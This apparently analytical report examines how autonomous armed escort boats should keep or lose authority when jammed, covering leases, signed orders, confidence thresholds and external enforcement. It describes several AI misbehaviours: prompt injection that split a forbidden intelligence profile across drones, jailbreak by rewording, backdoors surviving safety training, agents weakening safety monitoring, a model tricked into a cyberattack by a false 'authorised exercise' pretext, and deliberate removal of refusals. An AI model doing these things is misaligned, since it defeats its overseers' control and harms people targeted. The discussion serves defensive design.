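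Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and then decided to surface.

The evidence is less clear than the popular story, in which Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch that needed three officers' consent. Other submarine veterans have doubted that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied at all. Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the boat surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. Veterans also disagreed about the crew's orders, with some remembering a rule that only Moscow could authorise a nuclear launch and others recalling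 a spoken instruction that allowed one if an attack holed the hull.

Whether Arkhipov prevented a launch that a machine would have made depends on the machine's orders. Software ordered to fire only with Moscow's permission or after the hull was holed would have held fire without him. Software with permission to answer any underwater attack might have launched, because the explosions would have looked like an attack. If Orlov is right, the stronger argument for people is that an officer with a separate view of the situation could question the captain's interpretation. A second boat running the same software would be a poor substitute for that officer.

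### Nichols's case for commanding machines

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that the Pentagon should command AI agents as subordinates rather than treat them as tools. He defines an agent as a model with tools, memory and the ability to plan. Commanders would learn what each agent can do, tell it what to achieve within those abilities, and build trust by watching how it performs when communications are cut. He also wants units to run the models on their own hardware. An agent that depends on a company's remote servers has one more link that an enemy can sever.

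His evidence comes partly from dozens of agents he runs in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware. They act on his intent when he is unreachable, but their mistakes cost him only money. He acknowledges that this experience does not translate directly to combat. He proposes year-long pilots, each with ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The pilots would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and later add other non-kinetic work, but "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attack. As written, his argument therefore covers the boats' searching and reporting but not their six engagements.

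Hepworth and colleagues' case for "command" over "control" has a similar appeal, but neither argument settles who answers for a machine's mistake. Nichols concedes that answerability cannot pass down a chain of agents along with the tasks. A commander can withdraw a failed agent but cannot punish it, and in law it has no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the commander who fields the agents must be responsible for all of the risk. That is consistent with Army doctrine, but it can be unfair if the commander had no practical way to foresee what the software would do. In that case, the officials who tested and approved it should also be answerable.

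Nichols accepts that copies can also fail together, and cites Anthropic's experiments with models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. Suppose one patch of glare makes every boat in the convoy misread the same kind of vessel. At 95 per cent confidence, in the extreme case there is a 5 per cent chance that all six engagements hit the wrong target. The expected number of errors is still 0.3, as it would be with independent mistakes, but the errors occur together, and asking another boat to confirm the target would catch none of them. Nichols suggests inspecting the models' internal activity and retraining them. Both are sensible, but neither helps during the 40 minutes of separation.

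Agents can also misread intent. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Nichols's own practice makes this risk harder to dismiss, since he removes some models' trained refusals so that they will carry out his missions. He wants officials to retest any military model altered in this way, but in weapons, removing refusals would still take away one of the few things that resemble a subordinate's ability to say no.

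### Turning intent into an order software can check

A designer can keep the useful part of mission command by separating the purpose that guides choices from the limits that software can test. The planning software may use a language model to interpret the purpose. A simpler program then checks each proposed action and blocks any that would break the limits.

The convoy commander's order could read as follows. The distances and the confidence level are illustrative.

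| Part of the order | Wording | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring the merchant ships through the marked area undamaged. Destroying attack craft matters only where it protects the convoy. | Very little; the planner uses this to choose among permitted actions |
| Permitted throughout | Steer, avoid collisions, observe, report, warn vessels, and move between a threat and a merchant ship. | Whether the action is on the list |
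| Permitted within limits | Until minute 60, use force against an uncrewed attack craft inside the marked area if it is closing on the convoy and within 2,000 metres of it. The whole force may carry out at most six engagements. | Type, position, course, time and the number of engagements known so far |
| Prohibited | Do not use force against a crewed or unidentified vessel, or with a civilian within 500 metres of the target. Do not pursue outside the area. Do not accept wider authority from any message except a verified order. | Identification, distances, position and the source of an order |
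| Abort conditions | Break off if confidence in the target's identity falls below 95 per cent, people appear aboard, the craft turns away, the boat cannot fix its position to within 100 metres, or a stop order arrives. | Each condition, repeatedly until the engagement ends |

Suppose that at minute 30 a boat detects an attack craft inside the area with 97 per cent confidence. The craft is closing on a merchant ship 1,500 metres away, but a fishing vessel is 400 metres from the craft, so the checker blocks the attack. If the fishing vessel moves 600 metres away, the boat may fire, provided the other conditions hold and engagements remain. The boat needs a link only to check how many engagements remain.

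The 500-metre rule replaces a judgement about civilian harm that the commander would otherwise make at the time. It will sometimes be too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. The checker also relies on the boat's own estimates. If the recognition software labels a trawler as an attack craft with 97 per cent confidence, and the sensors miss the crew, the trawler passes every test.

The order will also fail to cover some threats. If a crewed attack boat approaches, stopping it would serve the order's purpose, but the order prohibits force. An officer following Army doctrine might depart from the order. The uncrewed boats may only warn, report and put themselves in the way, and the commander should know before sailing that this leaves the convoy less protected. Time limits and message verification need further engineering, because a clock can drift and an enemy can forge an order.

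### When every machine complies and the force does not

Checking each boat separately is not enough. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated reconnaissance mission in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (July 2026). Three drones and a ground vehicle each used a language model to turn the commander's order into structured actions. The commander ordered them to observe two sectors, keep out of a restricted zone, and not build or transmit a complete intelligence profile of "Facility X" without approval.

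The simulated enemy planted an instruction in the mission data for the machines to divide up the collection on Facility X and transmit each part separately. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material a model reads. One drone collected coordinates, another took images, the third recorded communications equipment, and the ground vehicle mapped access routes. Each action was permitted on its own, but together they made up the forbidden profile. The group also exceeded its total limit on radio transmissions, and one drone entered a sensitive zone without prior authorisation.

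The researchers compared three ways of monitoring the mission. One checked each machine alone. The second combined all reports centrally but treated missing reports as if nothing had happened. The third numbered the reports and kept an independent clock, so it could detect gaps and silence. When evidence was missing, it returned "unknown" instead of "no violation".

| Monitoring method | Violations found, no faults | One report lost | One machine jammed | False all-clears across the three tests |
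|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine alone | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central, ignoring gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Central, tracking gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The gap-tracking monitor found no more violations than the ordinary central monitor, but it never reported a mission as clean when it lacked the evidence. The same was true for three other kinds of group violation and in 500 randomised missions. When one relevant report was lost, the ordinary central monitor wrongly cleared all of those missions, while the gap-tracking monitor cleared none.

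Waiting less time before reporting a machine as silent detects jamming sooner but causes more false warnings. With a two-second limit, Kekatos and colleagues got about 2.9 false warnings per mission. A ten-second limit produced none but took about nine seconds to detect jamming. They considered five seconds the best compromise, with about 0.5 false warnings per mission and detection in roughly four seconds.

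They also tried the attack on seven language-model planners. The strongest hosted models refused the overt request but complied when the attacker reworded it or split it into innocent-looking pieces, so using a better model is not a sufficient defence.

These are controlled simulations of unarmed reconnaissance, and the researchers caution that the perfect scores do not measure accuracy in the field. They assumed that the enemy could deceive the planner but could not tamper with the monitors or forge a machine's identity. The monitors can detect only violations of rules that someone has written down.

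The convoy could break its rules without any enemy deception. If a designer gives each of the twelve boats permission for one engagement, the force can carry out twelve when the commander allowed six, even if every boat obeys its own limit. The limit of six has to apply to the whole force, but neither cut-off group can see how many engagements the other has used. Unless a group has used all six itself, its monitor can only return "unknown" on whether any remain. The order must state what a boat should do when its monitor returns "unknown".

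## Deciding what authority each function keeps

Since neither stopping everything nor carrying on with everything works for the convoy's boats, the designer has to choose a fallback for each function.

Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can perform one function autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. They ask designers to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in operations. Hepworth and colleagues likewise describe autonomy as a spectrum across functions such as sensing and engaging.

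### Scoring each function

The designer first lists everything the boat does that could go wrong without a link, and then scores each function on four points:

- whether anyone can undo the action
- how much harm a wrong action could do
- how much time there is to decide
- how fast the information behind the decision goes stale

A function can continue if its errors are minor and reversible. It should stop if they are irreversible, unless stopping could also lead to deaths and the boat's own sensors can provide current information. Urgency alone is a weak reason to let a boat act, because a fast decision based on old information may be wrong.

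The table applies this procedure to the convoy. It is a worked proposal for an invented case, not the doctrine of any armed force.

| Function | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Time to decide | Information goes stale in | Fallback when the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Yes | Low | Minutes | Minutes | Continue; keep station on the convoy |
| Collision avoidance | A turn, yes; a collision, no | High if it stops | Seconds | Seconds | Continue, with priority over everything else |
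| Sensing | Yes | Low | No decision needed | Seconds | Continue and record |
| Reporting | No; a transmission may reveal the boat | Low to moderate | Minutes | Minutes | Store everything; send short bursts unless the commander ordered silence |
| Jamming | Mostly, by switching it off | Moderate; it can cut friendly links | Seconds | Minutes | Hold, except for short bursts against an attacking craft |
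| Self-defence of the boat | No | High if the target is wrong | Seconds | Seconds | Evade and jam; no force solely to save the boat |
| Engaging a target the commander selected | No | High | About a minute | Minutes, unless the boat keeps the target in view | Continue within the order's limits, if the boat has kept the target in view |
| Selecting a new target | No | Highest | About a minute | Seconds for identity; unknown for the commander's reasons | Hold, except against a craft attacking a crewed ship, within the order's limits |

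Jamming scores worse than might be expected because it also disrupts friendly systems. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports that about 3 per cent of his drone team's sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. In a cut-off group, careless jamming by one boat could break the only links the group has left.

The self-defence row is stricter than American policy, under which supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels are easier to approve. It is stricter because an uncrewed boat, unlike a crewed warship, has no lives aboard to protect when it shoots back. But an enemy could then sink the escorts one by one from a distance before attacking the convoy. In empty water, a commander might reasonably accept a higher risk of hitting the wrong target and let the boats defend themselves with force.

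Commanders should approve the scores for each operation, because the possible harm depends on where the operation takes place. Daniels writes that American forces still need to clarify who holds authority over AI systems throughout the systems' life.

### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on how armed forces divide functions between people and machines under jamming. Both sides rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. The pilot needs the radio link most during the final approach, when it is also most likely to fail because hills and buildings block the signal near the ground and many vehicles carry jammers.

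Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept his own count of its results. The drones hit their targets on 43 per cent of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference.

Some designers replaced the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, gives the typical range of these drones as 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. But the spool is heavy and the cable snags on trees.

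Other designers kept the radio link but moved control of the last part of the flight onto the drone, an approach called terminal or last-mile guidance. Kateryna Bondar describes it in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target, confirms it by eye and activates the target lock. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away no longer needs its link when it enters the jammed area.

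By October 2025 this had become fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring. In June 2026, pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final stretch of the flight, according to Valle's Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026).

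Three more sources give success rates. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports much higher rates with AI. RBC-Ukraine relays a report in Le Monde about tests of TFL-1, a module that guides a drone for its last 400 to 500 metres. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a Russian Telegram channel's estimate for the Hornet, a partly AI-guided Ukrainian drone.

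| Source | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | 43% | No figure | One team's count, 2024–25 |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews, published 2025 |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | No method given, 2025 |
| RBC-Ukraine | No figure | 10 out of 10 | First test launches of one module |
| Modern Ghana | No figure | Above 80% | A Russian Telegram channel, 2026 |

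None of these is a controlled comparison, and "success" may mean different things in different rows. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so guidance helps them less than its headline figures suggest. Ten hits in ten launches is not conclusive, because a module with a true success rate of 74 per cent would achieve that about one time in twenty.

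By Jajcay's count, his team hit its target on 43 of every 69 sorties not lost to enemy jamming, or 62 per cent. Immunity to jamming could therefore explain a rise in the hit rate from 43 to roughly 62 per cent. Any further rise towards 80 would need another cause, such as steadier flying, easier targets or more generous counting. Terminal guidance very probably helps a great deal, but nobody has measured how much.

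### Homing on a chosen target and choosing a new one

The success rates measure how often a drone hit its target. In the standard Ukrainian method a person had already chosen that target, so the rates do not measure how often software would choose correctly.

Some Ukrainian companies want to take that further step. CSIS describes a kit from ZIR System that detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. The company is working towards drones that can fly to a set zone without communications, then find and attack targets there. The software is trained to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and a drone finding targets without an operator would depend on it to tell them apart.

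A homing weapon can also choose a new target by accident. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris that nobody had selected. For the convoy, a boat that loses its lock should therefore break off the attack, because looking for the nearest similar object would mean selecting a new target.

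The Ukrainian evidence supports only a short gap between a person's decision and the strike. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 30 seconds, whereas at minute 20 of the convoy's voyage, the commander's choice of targets is at least ten minutes old. Ukrainian companies also developed terminal guidance mainly for aircraft, and CSIS lists extending it to vessels as a remaining challenge.

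### How confident a boat must be

A boat deciding whether to fire can make two mistakes. It can attack a vessel that is not an attack craft, or it can let a real attacker through. Suppose the commander judges a wrongful engagement to be twenty times as bad as a missed attacker. If *p* is the probability that the vessel is an attack craft, holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × 1, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 20. Firing is the better choice only when

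*p* > 20 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 20/21, or about 95.2 per cent.

For any other ratio *R*, the threshold is *R*/(*R* + 1). A ratio of 5 gives 83 per cent and a ratio of 100 gives 99 per cent. The convoy order's threshold of 95 per cent implies a ratio of 19, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately. Since the commander chooses the threshold, setting the ratio is also the commander's job.

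The calculation assumes that an attacker always gets through if the boat holds fire. If steering into the attacker's path stops half of all attacks, holding fire does half as much harm on average, so the ratio doubles to 40 and the threshold rises to 40/41, or 97.6 per cent. Boats with good alternatives to force should therefore need more confidence before using force.

The result is only as good as the estimate of *p*, which a designer can easily confuse with the accuracy of the recognition software. Suppose the software correctly labels 95 per cent of attack craft but also mislabels 5 per cent of fishing boats as attack craft. If nine out of ten vessels in the area are attack craft, a vessel labelled as an attack craft has a 99 per cent probability of being one. If a fishing fleet arrives and only one vessel in ten is an attack craft, that probability falls to 68 per cent. Boats that keep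 using the old proportion will greatly overestimate this probability, although they can correct much of the error by counting the vessels they see.

Confidence also falls as information ages. Suppose the commander identified a craft at minute 10 with 99 per cent confidence and the boats then lost sight of it. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each minute that they confuse it with a harmless vessel, confidence in the identification after *t* minutes is 0.99 × 0.995^*t*. This falls below 95.2 per cent after about eight minutes and reaches 94.2 per cent by minute 20, when the boats may no longer fire. In crowded water, with a 2 per cent chance of confusion each minute, confidence falls below the threshold in less than two minutes. The boats can avoid most of this loss by keeping the craft in view, but their sensors cannot detect whether the commander still wants it attacked.

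The software should first check the engagement against the legal limits and the order's prohibitions, and compare *p* with the threshold only if the engagement passes, because a high *p* cannot override a legal limit. The formula lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, whereas the law forbids some attacks whatever their benefit. A state that judged a wrongful engagement only twice as bad as a missed attacker would get a threshold of 67 per cent, but it would still have the same duty to verify targets. In addition, *p* covers only the target's identity, not who is nearby.

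### Three positions at minute 20

At minute 20, ten minutes after the jamming began, two attack craft are 1,800 metres from a crewed merchant ship and closing at 40 knots, so they will reach it in about 87 seconds. The boats have kept one of the craft in view since the commander selected it, and the software's confidence in its identity is 99 per cent. The other is the fifth craft, which appeared at minute 15, and the software's confidence in its identity is 96 per cent. No other vessel is near, and the group still has engagements left.

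The boats have less than 87 seconds, because the order forbids force when a civilian is within 500 metres of the target. The merchant crew are civilians, so the boats must stop firing after about 63 seconds, just as the attackers become most dangerous. The commander may have intended this, to keep shots and debris away from the ship. If not, a reviewer should catch the problem before the convoy sails.

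In a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that a system should pause for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. His reason is that a machine that acts by default may finish before its supervisor can react, and the commander is then responsible for a decision that nobody made. He would still let machines act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, for example when they move or collect sensor data.

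He also wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce permission, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control. As evidence, he cites a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got a model to do most of the work by telling it that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise.

Oktenli's system has four possible outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort. Without a link, the boats cannot hand over to a human, so at minute 20 they hold and then abort both engagements. They can still block and jam. Oktenli's example is a munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Waiting may do little harm in that case, but in the convoy scenario people may die if the boats wait.

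His essay does not settle whether an order given at minute 0 counts as authorisation. If it does, there is little conflict between his view and acting on preset limits. His external check is worth adopting either way, because it can enforce preset limits as well as it can enforce a live decision.

**The system keeps acting within limits set beforehand.** Molloy, who interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian practitioners and experts, recommends this for mass drone attacks that move too fast for people to approve each response. Before the mission, people would still authorise its parameters and the rules for using force. This works well at minute 20, when both craft meet the order's conditions and the boats fire at both, because the commander has not yet cancelled anything and would approve.

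*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical and legal architecture in which a system that loses its link keeps its authority until it reaches the limits in its mission plan, and receives any cancellation only when the link returns. Its example is a search and rescue aircraft in a fictional exercise, where a late cancellation would probably do little harm. With an armed boat, the delay could lead to a wrongful attack. Under this architecture the commander's judgement governs every engagement, but without a link that includes only the judgement recorded in the plan.

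Annett and Giordano would never let a machine select a target without a live human decision, because they argue that only people can judge proportionality and the risk to civilians. They accept that human approval causes delay, but think it allows more accurate judgement. They also want immediate human approval for engagements, so at minute 20 their rule, like Oktenli's, has the boats hold fire on both craft.

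A Ukrainian drone pilot quoted by Kirichenko takes the looser view that AI may help with targeting once a human has identified the threat. Under this rule, the boats fire at the craft the commander selected but not at the fifth.

| Rule | Selected craft, minute 20 | Fifth craft, minute 20 | Same attack at minute 30, after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without current authorisation | Hold | Hold | Hold on both, as the commander wants |
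| Act within preset limits | Fire | Fire | Fire at both, despite the cancellation |
| Live decision for every engagement | Hold | Hold | Hold on both, as the commander wants |
| Live decision for selection only | Fire | Hold | Fire at the selected craft, despite the cancellation |
| Worked proposal | Fire | Block and jam; fire if confidence reaches 98% | As at minute 20, despite the cancellation |

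No rule can produce the right action at both minute 20 and minute 30, because the boats receive the same information at both times. The worked proposal permits force only when the boats can detect the reason for it themselves, in this case an attack in progress on a crewed ship. If the commander cancelled because of a ceasefire, stopping such an attack might still breach its terms, but would be easier to justify than hunting for targets. If the commander cancelled because of a fishing fleet, the main danger is that the boats misidentify a fishing vessel.

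Because of that danger, the proposal raises the order's threshold from 95 to 98 per cent, the rounded figure for boats that can also block an attacker. The fifth craft fails the test at 1,800 metres. As it comes closer, the cameras get a better view, and the boats' confidence level may rise enough for them to fire. If it does not, they can only keep blocking and jamming, and the merchant ship may be hit.

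The commander could reduce this risk by stationing an officer aboard one of the merchant ships and authorising that officer to approve targets. The officer would be a kilometre or two from the boats, and a jammer needs far more power, or a closer position, to break a link that short. A decision that takes 15 seconds would fit easily within the 63 seconds available.

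## Issuing orders that expire and can be verified

When the convoy commander cancels the boats' authority at minute 25, the cancellation fails because it works only if it reaches them. Asking the boats to acknowledge it doesn't help, since the acknowledgement can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no exchange of messages can solve it. If some exchange could guarantee agreement, there would be a shortest one. Its last message might not arrive, so the exchange would have to work without it. But then a shorter exchange would also guarantee agreement, which is a contradiction.

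The alternative is to give the boats authority that ends by itself unless the commander keeps renewing it.

### Authority as a lease

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this method for computer files. A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and each copy came with a lease of, say, 10 seconds. Before changing a file, the server requested approval from every leaseholder. If it couldn't reach one of them, it waited for that lease to run out and then made the change. It needed no message from the unreachable workstation because the lease ended at a known time.

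Gray and Cheriton contrasted this with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave workstations permanent rights and notified them when a file changed. If the notification didn't get through, a workstation could keep using an outdated file for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check.

For the convoy, the ship can broadcast a renewal every few minutes. To withdraw authority, the commander stops sending renewals. Gray and Cheriton handled widely shared files similarly, with one periodic extension for everybody. This method suits boats that are keeping radio silence, since they only have to listen. The commander should also send a cancellation because, if it arrives, it ends the boats' authority before the last renewal expires.

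Suppose the last renewal to reach the boats arrives at minute 10, just before the jamming.

| Lease length | Authority ends | Authority left after the cancellation at minute 25 | Time without authority to fire before minute 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Minute 20 | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Minute 40 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50 minutes | Minute 60 | 35 minutes, or 25 if the cancellation arrives at minute 50 | 0 minutes |

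The 50-minute lease ends at the same time as the original order. With the 10-minute lease, the boats lose permission to fire at minute 20, when the two attack craft in the earlier example are 1,800 metres from a merchant ship. After that, the boats can only block and jam.

Authority that outlasts a cancellation does harm, but so does authority that expires while the commander still wants it. The commander can't know which will happen when choosing how long the authority should last, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose a minute of unwanted authority is five times as bad as a minute without wanted armed defence, and let *p* be the probability that the commander still wants the boats armed. By the formula used for the confidence threshold, the boats should stay armed only while *p* is above 5/6, or 83 per cent.

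If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that the commander will withdraw the authority, *p* after *t* minutes is 0.99^*t*, which falls below 5/6 after about 18 minutes. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the boats can stay armed for about 36 minutes. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a busy coast needs a shorter lease than empty ocean. The commander can also set different lease lengths for different functions, such as 30 minutes for defending crewed ships and 10 for chasing a selected craft that is no longer attacking.

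### The longest possible delay

The delay in stopping is longest when the commander changes their mind just after a renewal gets through. It then equals the length of the lease plus any clock error. Ignoring clock error, a 30-minute lease can delay stopping by up to 30 minutes, though the delay in the convoy example is only 15.

Ordinary clock drift adds very little. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, a personal blog post by A. Jesse Jiryu Davis of the database company MongoDB, puts the maximum drift of common server clocks at about 50 parts per million. Software that corrects a clock can speed it up or slow it down by another 1,000 parts per million. Over 30 minutes, drift alone adds up to 0.09 seconds, and the combined worst case is 1.9 seconds. If the ship's clock and a boat's clock are both off by that much in opposite directions, they end up 3.8 seconds apart. Davis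 thinks a badly configured timer is a more likely problem than drift.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder with a slow clock keeps using a lease after it has expired, while a fast clock only ends the lease early. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025), a design for database leases, uses clocks that report the earliest and latest time it could be. With such clocks, a boat would stop firing once the latest possible time reached the expiry. The commander would treat the boats as disarmed only once the earliest possible time had passed the expiry.

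If a boat's clock takes its time from satellites, a forged signal could set it back and extend the boat's authority past its expiry time. It is safer to set every clock before sailing and ignore satellite time until the operation ends. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million will be off by less than a fifth of a second after an hour.

Other delays can be much larger than clock error:

- **Late messages.** If a lease runs for 30 minutes from receipt, a renewal that arrives five minutes late ends five minutes late. The renewal should state the time at which it expires.
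- **Attacks under way.** A boat may check its lease and then take a minute to attack. It should not start unless the lease will last until the final moment at which it could break off, and a weapon it cannot recall adds its time in flight to the delay.
- **A new commander.** If the ship sinks, its replacement may not know what authority the boats hold. Gray and Cheriton's restarted server had the same problem, and solved it by remembering the longest lease it had ever granted and waiting that long.

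Automatic renewals can defeat the purpose of a lease. Davis and colleagues describe a database server that keeps renewing its lease as leader even though a disk failure prevents it from doing any work. Their design lets a leader extend its lease only by completing work. In the convoy, the ship's computer might go on sending renewals after a fire had driven everyone off the bridge. A person should therefore approve each renewal, because an automatic renewal shows only that the transmitter works.

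Designers shouldn't assume that standard software handles leases correctly. Davis and colleagues found that two widely used programs for coordinating servers had known timing errors. Users had reported some of them in 2016, and none had been fixed by December 2025.

### Precedents in the law on mines

Mines operate without a communications link once laid, and for more than a century states have required some of them to expire. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss their target.

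The hour starts when control ends, just as a lease runs from its last renewal. If the rule applied to the convoy's boats, they would have to be harmless by minute 70, ten minutes after their order expires. An hour is too long for a boat, because at 30 knots it covers about 55 kilometres in that time, whereas a drifting mine usually moves only a few.

According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines. The convention is a precedent for the principle, but it does not bind the boats.

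Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is more useful to an engineer because it limits failure rates. It covers land mines, and its strictest figures apply to anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery or aircraft. At least 90 per cent of these must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, the backup must deactivate at least 99 per cent of those that remain.

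A similar standard for leases would give testers something to measure. If each of the twelve boats had a 10 per cent chance of staying armed after its lease expired, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one staying armed would be 72 per cent. At one in a thousand per boat, it would be about 1.2 per cent. A second timer that cuts power to the weapon could lower the rate, as long as it doesn't run the same software as the first.

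### Limits on area, target and number

A lease limits how long the boats may use force but not how much force they use. The boats could carry out all six permitted engagements in the first five minutes, so the order also needs its other limits. The target-type limit restricts which mistakes are possible, the area limit restricts where they can happen, and the count caps the number of engagements. Enforcing one count across two separated groups is harder than enforcing it on one boat.

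These limits can end the boats' authority before the lease does. The convoy order tells a boat to break off if it cannot fix its position to within 100 metres. Suppose the enemy jams satellite navigation along with the command link at minute 10, and a boat's position error then grows by 5 metres a minute. The error passes 100 metres at minute 30, so the 50-minute lease gives only 20 minutes of usable authority. The designer could add another source of position, such as radar bearings on a charted coast, or accept the shorter time. The designer should make this choice deliberately, because otherwise the commander will expect an armed escort after the boats have broken off.

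### Signed and numbered orders

An enemy who can jam the link may also be able to send forged orders over it. To guard against this, the commander's equipment adds a digital signature to each order using a secret key, and the boats check the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single character of the order makes the check fail. A captured boat holds only the public key, so the enemy cannot use it to sign new orders. If the whole force shared one secret key instead, an enemy who captured one boat could forge orders to all the others.

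The signature has to cover every detail that matters. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying each permission to a particular actor, action and target, and including a period of validity and a digital fingerprint of the details. Permission to attack track 14 then cannot be used to attack track 15. A signature doesn't show that the order is wise or that the right person was holding the key, and it doesn't protect a group against a member that sends false data under its own valid key. Allies also have to agree on whose keys the boats accept.

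An enemy can record a genuine order and replay it later with its signature still valid, so each order also needs a sequence number. The boat stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher. It must keep this number in memory that survives a restart, or it would then treat every old order as new.

Even with sequence numbers, an enemy can block an order and replay it after the commander has cancelled it. Suppose the boats hold renewal 7, from minute 10. The commander sends renewal 8 at minute 20 and cancellation 9 at minute 25, but the jamming blocks both. The enemy has recorded renewal 8 and plays it to the boats at minute 30. The boats accept it because its signature is genuine and its number is higher than 7.

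The expiry time then limits the damage. If every lease lasts 30 minutes from the moment the commander signs it, renewal 8 expires at minute 50, and the enemy has extended the boats' authority by ten minutes. If the lease ran from receipt, it would last until minute 60. A boat could prevent this extension by sending the ship a random number and accepting only a renewal that contains it, but that transmission may reveal the boat's position.

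| Attack on the order | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The enemy forges or alters an order | Signature |
| The enemy replays an order that the boat has already accepted | Sequence number |
| The enemy delays an order that the boat never received | Expiry time, eventually; a random number from the boat, at once |
| The enemy blocks a cancellation | Expiry of the lease |

### Checks outside the AI model

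These protections are useless if the AI that plans an attack can also decide whether its lease has expired. Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute is to enforce permission outside the model, preferably in hardware. For leases, a separate checking device would hold the public key, the highest sequence number and the timer, and it would control the only circuit that can fire the weapon. The circuit should need a continuous "permitted" signal from the device, so that the boat cannot fire if the device fails. Oktenli adds that such an enforcement layer can treat the AI as a black box, which would help a force that buys software it cannot inspect.

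Civilian software has similar designs. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a design that treats the AI agent as untrusted and puts a separate checkpoint in front of every action. The checkpoint applies three sets of rules: the permissions the agent holds, its owner's instructions, and the terms of the system it is trying to act on. The strictest result applies, and no approval can override a refusal. Each decision produces a signed receipt that identifies the exact version of the rules, so an investigator can rerun the decision.

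The receipts would suit a boat that has to account for what it did during 40 minutes alone. The checkpoint would need changes, because Kaul and colleagues make it a central service that a cut-off boat could not reach. The checkpoint can also call for human review, and without a link the boat would have to treat that as a refusal.

### Two proposals from November 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes enforcing a mission's limits on a dedicated chip. In its fictional search and rescue exercise, a chip on an uncrewed aircraft checks every manoeuvre against four rules and blocks any that breaks them, with or without a communications link. Headquarters checks the aircraft's records against two more rules after the link returns. Like a lease, each permission has an expiry, which limits how long anyone can rely on it after it is withdrawn. The chip also prevents the aircraft's credential from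 being copied, so an enemy who captures the aircraft cannot use another to impersonate it.

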